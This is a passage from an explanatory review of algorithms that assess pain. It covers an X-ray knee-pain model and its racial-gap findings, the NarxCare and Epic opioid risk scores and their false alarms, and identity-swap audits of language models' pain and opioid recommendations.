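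A model this inaccurate can still be informative about groups because individual errors tend to cancel out. The test included about 207 Black participants. If the model's errors for them were independent, the error in their average would be around 14.8 ÷ √207, or 1 point. Judging by how much of the gap the model removed, it estimated pain to be roughly 5 points worse on average for Black participants than for others. This difference is large compared with a 1-point error in the average, but hard to see in individual estimates with errors of about 15 points.

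Suppose a woman's answers give a KOOS score of 60 and the model estimates 80 from her X-ray. This difference could arise without her exaggerating. The questionnaire is imprecise, and Hill and colleagues note that a change in one person's score has to be at least 20 points before it clearly exceeds measurement error. The model might also have missed the damage, or her pain might have a cause that doesn't appear on an X-ray.

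Using the model to check patients' reports would also be unfair to Black patients. They report pain 6.1 points worse on average than other patients with the same model estimate, so their reports would look exaggerated more often. The risk is plausible in settings such as disability claims, where officials have to judge whether someone's pain prevents them from working. The US Social Security Administration, which decides such claims, helped to fund the study, though Pierson and colleagues do not propose this use.

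Hill and colleagues trained their own networks on X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and obtained a similar R² of 0.14 for pain. They also tried simpler yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a knee had a KOOS score below 50, which they regard as severe pain. The test included 10,699 knees, 472 of them with severe pain, and the network found 4 of the 472. It classified 95.5% of all knees correctly, slightly fewer than if it had always answered "no severe pain". A lower threshold for flagging a knee would have caught more of the painful ones.

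The networks did better on a looser definition of pain, a score below 86.1. They detected 404 of 710 painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. This suggests that an X-ray can show signs of pain even when a radiologist grades it 0, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many pain-free knees the networks also flagged.

### Shortcuts in the X-rays

A network can predict pain from an X-ray without detecting anything painful in the knee. If one clinic treats patients with worse pain and uses a different X-ray machine, the network can learn to predict pain by recognising the machine. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) warn that it could affect predictions of patients' outcomes, and recommend preparing the images carefully.

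A second 2024 study, by Hill, Koback and Schilling, showed how easily such shortcuts arise. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the researchers trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUROC as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The networks seem to have relied on traces of the clinic, the equipment and other differences between patient groups. Removing one clue helped little because the networks used others instead. They could even learn to identify the year an X-ray was taken.

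This is a serious challenge to Pierson and colleagues, who used the same collection of X-rays and the same type of network, ResNet-18. But Hill, Koback and Schilling caution that their results show only that shortcuts are possible. A network that can learn to recognise a clinic does not necessarily do so when predicting pain.

Pierson and colleagues had already run several checks. In the strongest, they trained the network on four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network explained 31% of the racial gap at the new site, compared with 7% for the grade. A network that relied mainly on quirks of particular clinics should have done much worse. The network's estimates also still predicted pain after the researchers adjusted for site, time of visit, age, sex, weight and other characteristics.

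Their heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most affect a prediction, are less convincing. The published example highlights the knee joint, as one would hope, but *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* points out that the refried-bean predictions also came with heatmaps, which were spurious. A highlighted joint is therefore weak evidence that the network has found a medical cause.

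Race is a harder shortcut to rule out. Radiologists can't reliably tell a patient's race from a bone X-ray, according to *Knee Imaging Biomarkers for Sex and Race* (Yi, Xin and colleagues, 2023). *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reports that neural networks can identify race from chest X-rays and other scans. A network that recognised Black patients could learn to predict worse pain for all of them. Its estimates would then seem to explain part of the racial gap without identifying any damage.

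Pierson and colleagues reply that their estimates still predicted pain after adjustment for race, income and education, and that within each group they predicted it better than the grade did. This shows that the network did more than recognise race, but recognising race may still have contributed to the 43%.

A network retrained without any Black participants had no opportunity to learn that Black people report more pain, yet it still explained about 20% of the gap. That makes 20% a more cautious estimate of what the X-rays explain. The experiment cannot show whether the rest of the 43% comes from kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, as Pierson and colleagues suppose, or partly from the network recognising race.

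### Whether a report should need confirmation

Some critics object to the project even if the network works as intended. Katz, Graham and Buchman (2025) argue that much racial inequality in pain care comes from clinicians not trusting what patients say about their own bodies, and that believing patients only after a machine has confirmed their pain isn't trust. They describe a hypothetical patient with severe back pain whose doctor orders a new test for biological signs of pain. The test is inconclusive, and the doctor sends the patient home with advice to keep taking over-the-counter painkillers. The patient now has to dispute a supposedly objective test as well as persuade a sceptical doctor.

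This criticism is only partly fair to the study itself. Pierson and colleagues treated patients' reports as the standard and tested the radiologists' grades against them, and the grades performed poorly. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the model as an unusual case of software developed specifically to remedy health disparities. A clinician who read the study would have more reason to believe a Black patient who reported pain despite a low grade, even if the hospital never used the model.

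A surgeon who believes a patient's report of pain can still have a legitimate reason to want an X-ray. Replacing a knee won't relieve pain that comes from somewhere else, such as the hip, so the surgeon needs evidence about the source. The X-ray helps the surgeon judge whether an operation would work. This reason doesn't apply to every decision about pain, since a doctor can recommend exercises or adjust a painkiller without an image that explains the patient's pain score.

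The objection is much stronger against some uses of the model than others. A high estimate could help a patient whose surgeon had dismissed her pain because of a low grade. But the same software would give low estimates to many people in severe pain, and a doctor who took a low estimate as proof that a patient wasn't in pain would be making the mistake that Katz and colleagues fear. The study also illustrates their point, because Black patients had reported worse knee pain for years, but it took a neural network to show that much of the unexplained difference might lie in the knee.

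### Replications and clinical use

Pierson and colleagues called for tests in independent populations, but most later research has used the same data. The 2026 review of models for predicting knee osteoarthritis found that 97% of the studies had trained models on Osteoarthritis Initiative data, and only 27% had tested them on outside data.

*Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative dataset assembled by researchers at Emory University in Atlanta. It contains 503,261 X-rays from 83,011 patients at four hospitals, and about 40% of the patients are Black. Pain scores were recorded during ordinary care on a scale from 0 to 10. Knee pain averaged 4.7 among Black patients and 3.6 among white patients, so this dataset also shows a racial gap.

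In *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) compared four models that predict reported pain, using data from 17,157 of these patients. All four had an average error between 2.0 and 2.2 points. They performed similarly across age groups, sexes and races, though they slightly underestimated older patients' pain. With an error of 2 points, a model could easily predict a 5 for someone who reports a 7. Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that doctors still need to do a full clinical evaluation.

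This work shows that researchers can train pain models on a more diverse group of patients, but it does not replicate the main 2021 result. Chavoshi and colleagues did not test how much of the racial gap their models explained, or whether the models explained more of it than the grade did. Equal errors for Black and white patients would not answer either question.

Better scans might explain more of the pain, and Hill and colleagues expect MRI to add a good deal of information. But in *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity*, a model using radiologists' scores of X-ray features estimated pain slightly better than one using their scores of MRI scans.

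Pierson and colleagues suggested showing doctors the model's estimate and a heatmap to help them make decisions. As of late 2026, no hospital appears to have adopted the model. Before one does, researchers would need to find out how surgeons respond to a low estimate for a patient who reports severe pain, and whether the patients who newly qualify for surgery have less pain afterwards.

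## Opioid risk scores from prescription and hospital records

An opioid risk score is meant to predict overdose or addiction, not pain, but it can determine whether a patient who reports pain gets medicine. Software often calculates the score from records of the drugs a patient has already received. Doctors may see it before they prescribe an opioid, and pharmacists before they dispense one. Most of these patients can describe their own pain, unlike nursing-home residents with severe dementia. But a doctor can accept that a patient's pain is 8 out of 10 and still refuse her the drug that relieved it last time because of her score.

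### How NarxCare calculates its scores

The most widely used scores in the United States come from NarxCare, a product of Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health). It draws on state databases called prescription drug monitoring programmes, which record the opioids, sedatives, stimulants and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense to each person. Most states require clinicians to check these databases before prescribing such drugs. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare.

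Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) explains that many hospitals display the scores at the top of a patient's record or alongside vital signs. The company encourages clinicians to look at them early in a visit, so a doctor may know a patient's score before asking about the pain.

Each patient gets three Narx Scores, one each for narcotics (opioids), sedatives and stimulants. To calculate the narcotic score, the software counts the patient's prescribers, pharmacies, drug doses and days of overlapping prescriptions over four periods, from the past 60 days to the past two years. It converts each count to a scale from 0 to 99 that roughly matches the patient's percentile among people in the state's database. It then averages the four periods and takes a weighted average of the results. Bamboo Health gives this example:

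| Factor | Count over two years | Average scaled value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 15 | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 6 | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose (mg of morphine or equivalent) | 7,364 | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping days | 65 | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| **Total** | | | **8** | **504** |

Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63. The last digit is the number of active opioid prescriptions, here 2, so the patient's narcotic score is 632.

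A separate Overdose Risk Score also ranges from 000 to 999. It comes from a logistic regression, a formula that weights several inputs to estimate how likely an outcome is. The version described in 2023 has nine inputs, and the company now lists ten. The total opioid dose over the past year counts most, at about 25–30%, followed by the number of pharmacies. All the inputs come from the prescription databases, so the formula can't account for a diagnosis or how much pain the patient reports.

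### Kathryn's case

The best-known account of harm from NarxCare is WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021). Kathryn, a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan, had endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. In July 2020, a hospital admitted her in severe pain and gave her intravenous opioids. On the fourth day, a staff member told her she would get no more, mentioned "how high some scores are in your chart" and said she needed help "that is not pain-related". The hospital discharged her while she was still in pain. About two weeks later, her gynaecologist's office ended her care in a letter that cited "a report from the NarxCare database".

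The letter is good evidence that NarxCare contributed to Kathryn losing her gynaecologist. NarxCare's role in the hospital's decision is less certain, because the staff member spoke of scores and prescriptions without naming it, and WIRED gives only Kathryn's account of the conversation. The article does not report her scores.

Prescriptions for Kathryn's two dogs may explain her high scores. Their vets had prescribed opioids, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and barbiturates. Pharmacies record animals' prescriptions under the owner's name, so she may have appeared to be getting several drugs from many doctors. But Appriss told WIRED that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score. Kathryn also took an opioid and a benzodiazepine herself, a combination that increases the risk of overdose and could have worried a doctor even without a score. Nobody can tell how much the dogs' prescriptions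 contributed without seeing how the scores were calculated.

If Kathryn's account is accurate, the staff member treated the scores as evidence about the source of her distress. NarxCare has no information about that, and even someone misusing opioids can have a painful cyst.

Another patient's account links a score more directly to a refusal. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, Elizabeth Amirault described a hospital visit in Indiana in August 2022, when she was awaiting a scan before a hip replacement. She recalled a nurse practitioner saying, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

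### How illness and distance can raise a score

People with a serious illness often see several specialists and take high doses, both of which raise a Narx Score. *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people with cancer made up a fifth of the patients who met a common definition of "doctor and pharmacy shopping", or collecting prescriptions from many places.

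Even patients who follow the guidelines can get a raised score. Bamboo Health designed the Narx Scores so that someone who takes large amounts from one prescriber and one pharmacy would score between 200 and 500, while about 78% of people in the databases score 200 or less. A clinician who treats a score of 450 as a warning would therefore be suspicious of a patient whose severe pain another doctor has treated as recommended.

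Distance from a clinic is a less direct cause. WIRED reported that NarxCare notes how far patients travel for care, and a 2018 company blog post raised the possibility of using such data. Appriss denied that the scores use distance, and it is not among the published inputs. But people who live far from a regular doctor may rely on urgent care and emergency departments, where they see someone different each time. Bamboo Health's guide describes a man with back pain who had 17 prescribers in a year and a narcotic score of 671. The guide says this pattern can result from poor access to care, or from a clinic whose staff take turns seeing patients.

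Treatment for addiction can also raise the Overdose Risk Score, because the formula counts buprenorphine, an opioid that substantially reduces the risk of dying from opioid addiction. WIRED reports that six pharmacies turned away Ryan Ward, a Florida man who had taken buprenorphine for years. A pharmacist at another pharmacy saw his very high score, realised that refusing the drug made no sense and filled the prescription.

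### Why precision falls when an outcome is rare

Bamboo Health developed the Overdose Risk Score using just over 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who had died of an unintentional overdose, and about 500,000 who had received controlled drugs and had not. The company later tested it on about 400 deaths and 32,000 other patients in a second state:

| | Original state, 2013–2016 | Second state, 2017–2023 |
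|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 57% | 63% |
| Specificity | 81% | 41% |
| Precision | 75% | 52% |

A precision of 75% suggests that three out of four flagged patients will die of an overdose, which is far from true. The figures in the first column are consistent only if half the people in the calculation had died. Among 100 people who died and 100 who did not, a score with this sensitivity and specificity would flag 57 and 19, and 57 of 76 is 75%. In a real clinic, deaths are much rarer, so the false alarms come from a far larger group:

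| Share of patients with the outcome | Precision at 57% sensitivity and 81% specificity |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 75% |
| 1 in 9 | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |

The results from the second state are worse for a different reason. The score flagged 63% of the people who had died but also 59% of those who had not, so clinicians could learn almost nothing from a flag. Bamboo Health points out that illicit opioids, which the databases do not record, were by then causing many more of the deaths. Very high scores were still somewhat informative. In the test data, 4.2% of people who scored 600 or more had died, compared with 1.0% of those below 200. But the group below 200 was so large that it included more than half of all the deaths. The company has since developed a second version, which it says performed better in validation.

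### Rebuilding the score from its published inputs

In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Wang, Stofer and colleagues tried to reconstruct the Overdose Risk Score from Bamboo Health's technical document. They calculated similar inputs from California's prescription database and a large collection of US insurance claims, then trained logistic regressions, neural networks and other models. They also added patients' ages and neighbourhood details such as income and education, and rebalanced the training data in several ways because the outcome was rare.

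Precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with Bamboo Health's 0.75. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its training data. But the rarity of the outcome is enough to explain most of the gap. It occurred in about 1% of the California patients, and the insurance claims had one case for every eight non-cases. At those rates, the original score would have a precision of about 0.03 and 0.27, respectively.

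The reconstruction also predicted different outcomes from NarxCare. California's database doesn't record overdoses, so the researchers used the start of medication for opioid addiction as a substitute. This misses many people who get no treatment or receive methadone from specialist clinics. In the claims data, they predicted a range of opioid-related diagnoses. The claims also lacked pharmacy identifiers, so those models were missing one of the score's most important inputs. Wang and colleagues say they have not shown NarxCare's scores to be wrong.

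The study does show that these inputs produce many false alarms when the outcome is uncommon. WIRED describes an earlier reconstruction by the economist Angela Kilby that had a similar result. Kilby used insurance records of about 7 million people to predict diagnoses of opioid addiction. Only 11% of the patients who scored in the top 1% had the diagnosis, and fewer than one in 20 of those in the top 5% did.

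### How Epic's score ranks well but misses most cases

Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many US hospitals, has its own Opioid Risk Score. It uses health records to predict whether a patient will overdose or be diagnosed with opioid use disorder (the clinical term for opioid addiction) within a year. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of Epic’s risk of opioid abuse and overdose model*, tested it on 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems, none of whom had the diagnosis at the start. They used the scores that Epic's software had calculated, unlike the researchers who had to reconstruct NarxCare.

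| | Flagged as high risk | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose or new diagnosis within a year | 185 | 2,177 |
| Neither | 2,480 | 699,926 |

The score had a c-statistic (another name for the AUROC) of 0.815, which Hooker and colleagues call excellent. Yet the system flagged only 185 of the 2,362 patients with the outcome, a sensitivity of 7.8%, and 93% of the patients it flagged did not have the outcome.

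These results are compatible because the c-statistic measures how well the score ranks patients across its whole range, whereas the flag depends on a single cut-off. The system flagged only 0.4% of patients. Those patients had the outcome about 20 times as often as the average patient, so the ranking was informative. But the average risk was so low that only 6.9% of flagged patients had the outcome, and most of the patients who went on to have it ranked above average but below the top 0.4%.

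Lowering the cut-off would catch more of them but produce many more false alarms. If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a model with this c-statistic would have to flag about 10% of the patients without the outcome to catch half of those with it. That would mean roughly 1,200 correct flags and 70,000 false alarms, a precision below 2%.

Anson's news article *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* gives the false positive rate as 92.2%, but that figure is the miss rate. The actual false positive rate, the share of patients without the outcome who were flagged, was 0.35%. That still amounts to 2,480 people whose doctors might now hesitate to treat their pain.

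Some of those flags may have been right, because a flagged patient with an undiagnosed addiction would count as a false alarm. Doctors do not always record the opioid misuse they notice, according to a survey of 1,470 primary care clinicians described in Psychiatric News' *Primary Care Professionals See More Opioid Misuse Than They Record* (2026). These gaps in the records could also hide more patients with an addiction whom the scores had failed to flag.

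In Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, Hooker said the main problem was combining overdose and addiction in one prediction. Because an addiction diagnosis counts as an outcome, the model leaves out people already diagnosed with addiction, although they can overdose too. Epic's training data are also old, dating from 2015 to 2018.

### Which patients the scores flag wrongly

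Bamboo Health says NarxCare does not use race, ethnicity, insurance status or payment method. A score that leaves these out can still be less accurate for some patients, because a patient's number of prescribers or dose can depend on disability, income or access to a regular doctor.

The clearest evidence of unequal errors concerns people who are disabled or in severe pain. Gerald Cochran and colleagues recruited 1,523 people who were collecting opioids from pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, and compared a NarxCare score with their answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. Bamboo Health presents the study as independent validation, but Buonora and colleagues, who report a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 13%, consider the agreement poor to fair. People with more severe pain and people who were disabled, retired or on leave from work were among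 the most likely to have a high score without a high-risk questionnaire result. Patients may have under-reported their drug use on the questionnaire, but that would explain the pattern only if people in worse pain did so more often.

Evidence on income and race is less direct. In *Examining Bias in the Narxcare Score*, Wang, Snell and colleagues analysed two features of California's records that they regard as important to the scores: having three or more prescribers and having overlapping prescriptions. Both were more common in neighbourhoods with more poor, less educated, older or disabled people. Multiple prescribers were also more common where more residents were white, Native American, Pacific Islander or Hispanic, but overlapping prescriptions were less common where more residents were Asian or Hispanic. The study compared neighbourhoods rather than individual patients. It also can't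 show whether the scores were wrong, because people in poorer areas may have a higher risk of overdose as well as more prescribers.

To settle that question, researchers would need to compare the rates of misses and false alarms by group. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found no public analysis of this kind for NarxCare. The US Veterans Health Administration has done more to check its own model, STORM, which predicts overdose and suicide-related events. Its developers found that it was less accurate for veterans who were older, non-white or female, and were working to reduce the differences.

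The Opioid Risk Tool, an older questionnaire that the pain specialist Lynn Webster published in 2005, added points for a history of childhood sexual abuse only if the patient was female. Webster had found a study linking such abuse to addiction in girls but no study linking them in boys. A later version removes this difference, though WIRED reports that the old version still seems to be in some record systems.

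WIRED also interviewed Bev Schechtman, who went to hospital with kidney stones in 2017. She says that after she disclosed she had been abused as a child, a doctor refused her intravenous pain relief and told her the abuse made addiction more likely. The account doesn't show that the doctor used the questionnaire, but the reasoning was the same. Bamboo Health says NarxCare has never contained information about sexual assault.

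### Whether scores change prescribing

Patients' accounts and company figures suggest that the scores affect prescribing, but neither shows by how much. WIRED reports that Appriss presented data from six states in which the decline in opioid prescribing sped up by about 10% after NarxCare was introduced. Other policies may have contributed to the faster decline. The figure also doesn't separate prescriptions patients needed from those they were better off without. When asked about effects on patients' lives, a company manager said Appriss was looking for data.

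The underlying prescription databases have been studied more extensively than the scores. In one survey of patients whose clinicians had checked a database, 43% reported cuts in prescribing that increased their pain and reduced their quality of life. Using insurance claims from 38 states that introduced monitoring between 2004 and 2014, Kilby found that cuts in opioid prescribing led to higher medical spending, more pain among hospital patients and more missed workdays. Kilby had expected fewer opioids to make patients healthier and more productive. These results concern access to prescription records, so they cannot isolate the effect of adding a score.

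KFF Health News reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has warned of medical practices dismissing patients because of prescription data, which could leave their pain untreated. Refusing opioids may not prevent overdoses either. WIRED cites research in which stopping long-term opioids without effective alternative care was associated with nearly three times the risk of overdose death. Doctors may be more likely to stop the drugs when a patient is already in trouble, which could explain part of the association.

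As of 2023, nobody had evaluated NarxCare's effect on patients, according to McElfresh and colleagues. Researchers have used randomised designs to measure what happens when clinicians use STORM's risk estimates to select patients for a prevention programme.

### The case for screening

These scores are meant to prevent overdose deaths. McElfresh and colleagues count 106,699 fatal drug overdoses in the United States in 2021, most of them involving an opioid. Although illicit drugs now cause many of these deaths, *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* reports about 280,000 overdose deaths from prescription opioids between 1999 and 2022. A doctor who doesn't know that a colleague has prescribed a benzodiazepine could endanger the patient by adding an opioid.

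A plain list of prescriptions would alert the doctor to that combination, so a score has to offer more. It can save time when the list is long. It might also detect combinations of risks that simple rules miss, particularly if it includes medical history. *Development and evaluation of machine learning algorithms* describes UK models that predict opioid-related deaths from records including past substance abuse and lung and liver disease. When tested on 337,015 new patients, the models had c-statistics of about 0.82, close to Epic's result. Deaths are rarer than diagnoses of addiction, so precision is likely to be a problem for these models as well.

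Low precision is tolerable if a flag leads to help that does little harm when the flag is wrong. A doctor could offer naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, or ask whether the patient would like treatment for addiction. Neither requires taking away a painkiller. If 93 of 100 flagged patients get naloxone they never use, that does much less harm than leaving those 93 people in pain.

A randomised trial may soon show whether flagging patients can prevent overdoses. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes the trial's design, which covers primary care practices in UPMC, a health system based in Pennsylvania. Every week, software calculates each eligible patient's risk of overdose in the next three months and identifies those whose risk is elevated. To find out whether such a system is safe for people in pain, researchers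 would also have to measure pain and opioid prescribing among wrongly flagged patients.

### Whether a score displaces the patient's testimony

Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that doctors use opioid risk scores both to guide prescribing and, when pain has no visible cause, to decide whether to believe the patient. On this account, the score serves as a "marker of trustworthiness", so a high score discredits whatever the patient says. Because the score reflects patterns in a population, it is a poor guide to any one person's honesty. Pozzi concludes that patients suffer testimonial injustice, Fricker's term for a loss of credibility due to prejudice.

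Pozzi adds that the software makes such injustice harder to correct. A patient whose doctor is prejudiced can hope that another doctor will be fairer, but her score appears at every clinic and pharmacy that uses the system. Pozzi accepts that doctors may discount a patient's report for a valid reason.

The evidence for this account is insufficient. Pozzi treats the score as decisive in Kathryn's discharge, but WIRED's reporting does not fully support that. Pozzi also cites interviews in which clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying prescription records, except for acute conditions they could verify. The interviews show that these records can outweigh a patient's report, but the clinicians might have reacted the same way to a list of prescriptions with no score.

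In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) points out that systematic research is lacking on whether clinicians discount patients' reports because of prejudice, and argues that critics must demonstrate epistemic injustice (the broader category that includes testimonial injustice) instead of presuming it. A doctor may trust a computer too readily without any prejudice against the patient. Discounting a report can also be a reasonable response to evidence. If a validated score predicted addiction better than patients or doctors could, relying on it would not obviously wrong anyone.

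Hummel nevertheless accepts the charge against NarxCare. He concludes that the score discredits patients and clinicians who have relevant knowledge, because it is inaccurate and wrongly flags more people with disabilities and severe pain. This seems inconsistent with his own standard, since Cochran's study found errors in the scores but did not examine whether clinicians disbelieved the patients or whether prejudice was the reason. There is good evidence that NarxCare can contribute to under-treatment, but weaker evidence that it does so through testimonial injustice.

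Hummel's hypothetical also fails to distinguish a patient's judgment of her addiction risk from her report of pain. Patients may well be poor judges of their own risk, and an accurate score could justify a doctor in discounting a patient's assurance that she will be fine, but it would give the doctor no reason to doubt that she is in pain. A high-risk patient in severe pain needs a safer treatment, and the doctor can't choose one well without taking her report seriously.

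Bamboo Health says that clinicians make the decisions, that nobody should use its scores as the sole reason for giving or refusing medication, and that the Overdose Risk Score "does not predict" whether a patient will overdose. Yet its 2023 document describes the score as an indicator of "the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death", and McElfresh and colleagues found user guides that recommended specific actions for different score ranges. A clinician could reasonably take such a score as a prediction.

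WIRED reports that doctors fear prosecution if they prescribe more than their peers or treat patients whom the software rates as high-risk. The company's warning does not remove that fear, and doctors may feel safer refusing a prescription than having to justify one.

A patient who thinks her score is wrong can't open NarxCare, but she can ask the state for her prescription records and request corrections. This might help someone whose record includes another person's prescriptions, but it wouldn't help a cancer patient whose records correctly list six specialists.

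## Language models asked to rate and treat pain

A general-purpose language model can read a patient's notes, estimate their pain and recommend a drug in a single answer. Opioid risk scores depend on prescriptions and other records, whereas a language model uses whatever is in the notes, which can include the patient's self-report, race and housing, and any doubts a doctor wrote down. All of these could affect treatment, even when the patient has described their pain clearly.

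### How an identity-swap test works

Researchers usually look for this kind of bias with an identity-swap test, also called a counterfactual audit. They give a model the same written case many times, such as a broken thigh bone after a fall from a ladder, changing only the patient's identity. The patient might be a 45-year-old white man in one version and a 45-year-old Black woman in another. A consistent difference in the answers must then come from the change of identity. Hospital records don't allow such a clean comparison because real patients never differ only in race.

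Language models also change their answers at random. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, reran identical prompts and found that clinical decisions differed between runs 2.5% to 23.7% of the time, depending on the model. If a model changes 10% of its answers when a Black patient replaces a white one, and also changes 10% when the same prompt is rerun, the first result is not evidence of racial bias.

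### No difference in 40 cases, several in 1,000

*Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (Young, Enichen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real hospital cases of back pain, abdominal pain, headache and muscle or joint pain. The researchers removed the patient's race and sex from each case, then added every combination of six racial groups and two sexes, making 480 versions in total. Neither race nor sex affected the pain ratings or the opioid recommendations.

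GPT-4 most often rated pain as severe and Gemini most often rated it as moderate, yet Gemini had about twice the odds of recommending a strong opioid, according to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*. A model's pain rating therefore does not reliably predict the treatment it will recommend.

In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) gave GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the questions from Hoffman and colleagues' study of 222 medical trainees. Pain ratings were similar for Black and white patients overall, but Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements about racial biology, compared with 12% for the trainees. Where such beliefs were present, Black patients were less likely to get a high pain rating, though this finding pools humans with models. The estimate for GPT-4 alone is too imprecise to show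 whether it shared the pattern.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test in *LLM-Guided Pain Management*. They used a language model to write 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in people with cancer, and two doctors checked the results. Each case had a control version, which called the person only "patient", and 33 versions that added a race, sexual orientation, gender identity, income, housing status or some combination of these. Ten models answered ten questions about every version, giving 3.4 million responses. Only one question was about which painkiller to give, so each identity had 10,000 drug recommendations, 5,000 of them for pain without cancer.

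These are the main results for the cases without cancer. An odds ratio above 1 means that the models were more likely to recommend an opioid for that group than for the control.

| Patient described as | Given an opioid | Odds ratio | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patient" (control) | 38% | 1 | None (score of 2.84) |
| Black and homeless | 41% | 1.73 | +1.19 |
| Homeless | 41% | 1.64 | +1.45 |
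| White and homeless | Not given | 1.61 | +1.40 |
| Black and gay or lesbian | Not given | 1.31 | +0.04 |
| Low-income | 36% | 0.78 | +0.51 |
| Middle-income | 36% | 0.72 | Not given |

Omar and colleagues say that unemployed patients also got higher risk scores (+0.27) and fewer opioids, but give no figure for the opioids.

The odds ratios are much larger than the percentages suggest. A rise from 38% to 41% is an odds ratio of about 1.15, but the statistical model gives 1.73. This is probably because it compares versions of the same case, and in most cases the answer is the same whoever the patient is. Identity matters mainly in borderline cases. If a language model would give the control patient an opioid half the time, an odds ratio of 1.73 raises that to 63%. Across all 5,000 answers, Black homeless patients get about 160 extra opioid recommendations.

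In the cancer cases, 80% of the controls and 85% of the Black homeless patients were given opioids. The paper's abstract reports rates above 90%, but no rate in its results table is that high.

Omar and colleagues find it hard to reconcile the extra opioids with the higher risk scores. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the score averages three ratings from 1 to 10:

risk score = (addiction risk + drug-seeking risk + (10 − compliance)) ÷ 3

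For homeless patients, the models lowered the compliance rating from 7.39 to 4.66, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase in risk. Expected drug misuse contributed less. A stereotype linking poverty with addiction could explain why low-income patients got fewer opioids, but not why middle-income patients got even fewer.

By far the largest effect was on the question of whether psychological stress was affecting the pain. The models answered yes for 49% of control patients and 84% of Black homeless patients with the same symptoms. As with knee pain, a doctor who blames stress may search less thoroughly for a physical cause.

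### Why the results differ

Young and colleagues could easily have missed differences as small as these. With 480 versions per model, each racial group had 80 answers. If about a third of those recommended a strong opioid, a simple comparison of two groups would reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. Omar and colleagues could detect gaps of 3 points or less.

The groups the studies covered matter at least as much. The biggest effects in the larger study were for homelessness, which Young and colleagues did not test. Adding a race to "homeless" made little difference (1.73 for Black patients and 1.61 for white patients, against 1.64 with no race given). Omar and colleagues emphasise that Black patients got more opioids, but housing had a larger effect than race in their figures.

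Research on emergency triage, where a model decides how urgently a patient should be seen, fits this explanation. Jarrett and colleagues (2026) found that homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), Aljohani, Ho and colleagues report that a history of substance use changed 26% of one model's urgency ratings, mostly downwards. When the notes ruled out substance use, 13% changed.

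The most thorough test for racial and sex bias is Young and Matthews's *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). They tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on six cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a set of clinician-written cases. Some versions of the cases stated the patient's race and sex, and others only implied race through a name. None of 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, no group's average pain rating differed by more than 0.17 points out of 10.

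A few differences stood out within single models, all favouring Black patients. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men when its reasoning mode was on. This is the reverse of the bias that Hoffman and colleagues found in some trainees. But on Q-Pain, the test ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in only 170 of 238 comparisons on whether to offer an opioid, so it could have missed a 3-point gap like the one for homeless patients.

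The wording of the cases could also contribute. Young and colleagues used real hospital notes, where one word about identity might have less effect than in a short invented case. Names can affect the results too. In the 2026 test, one model seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's, but Young and Matthews noticed that the gap came almost entirely from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. If they had used only that name for white men, they might have reported a racial difference.

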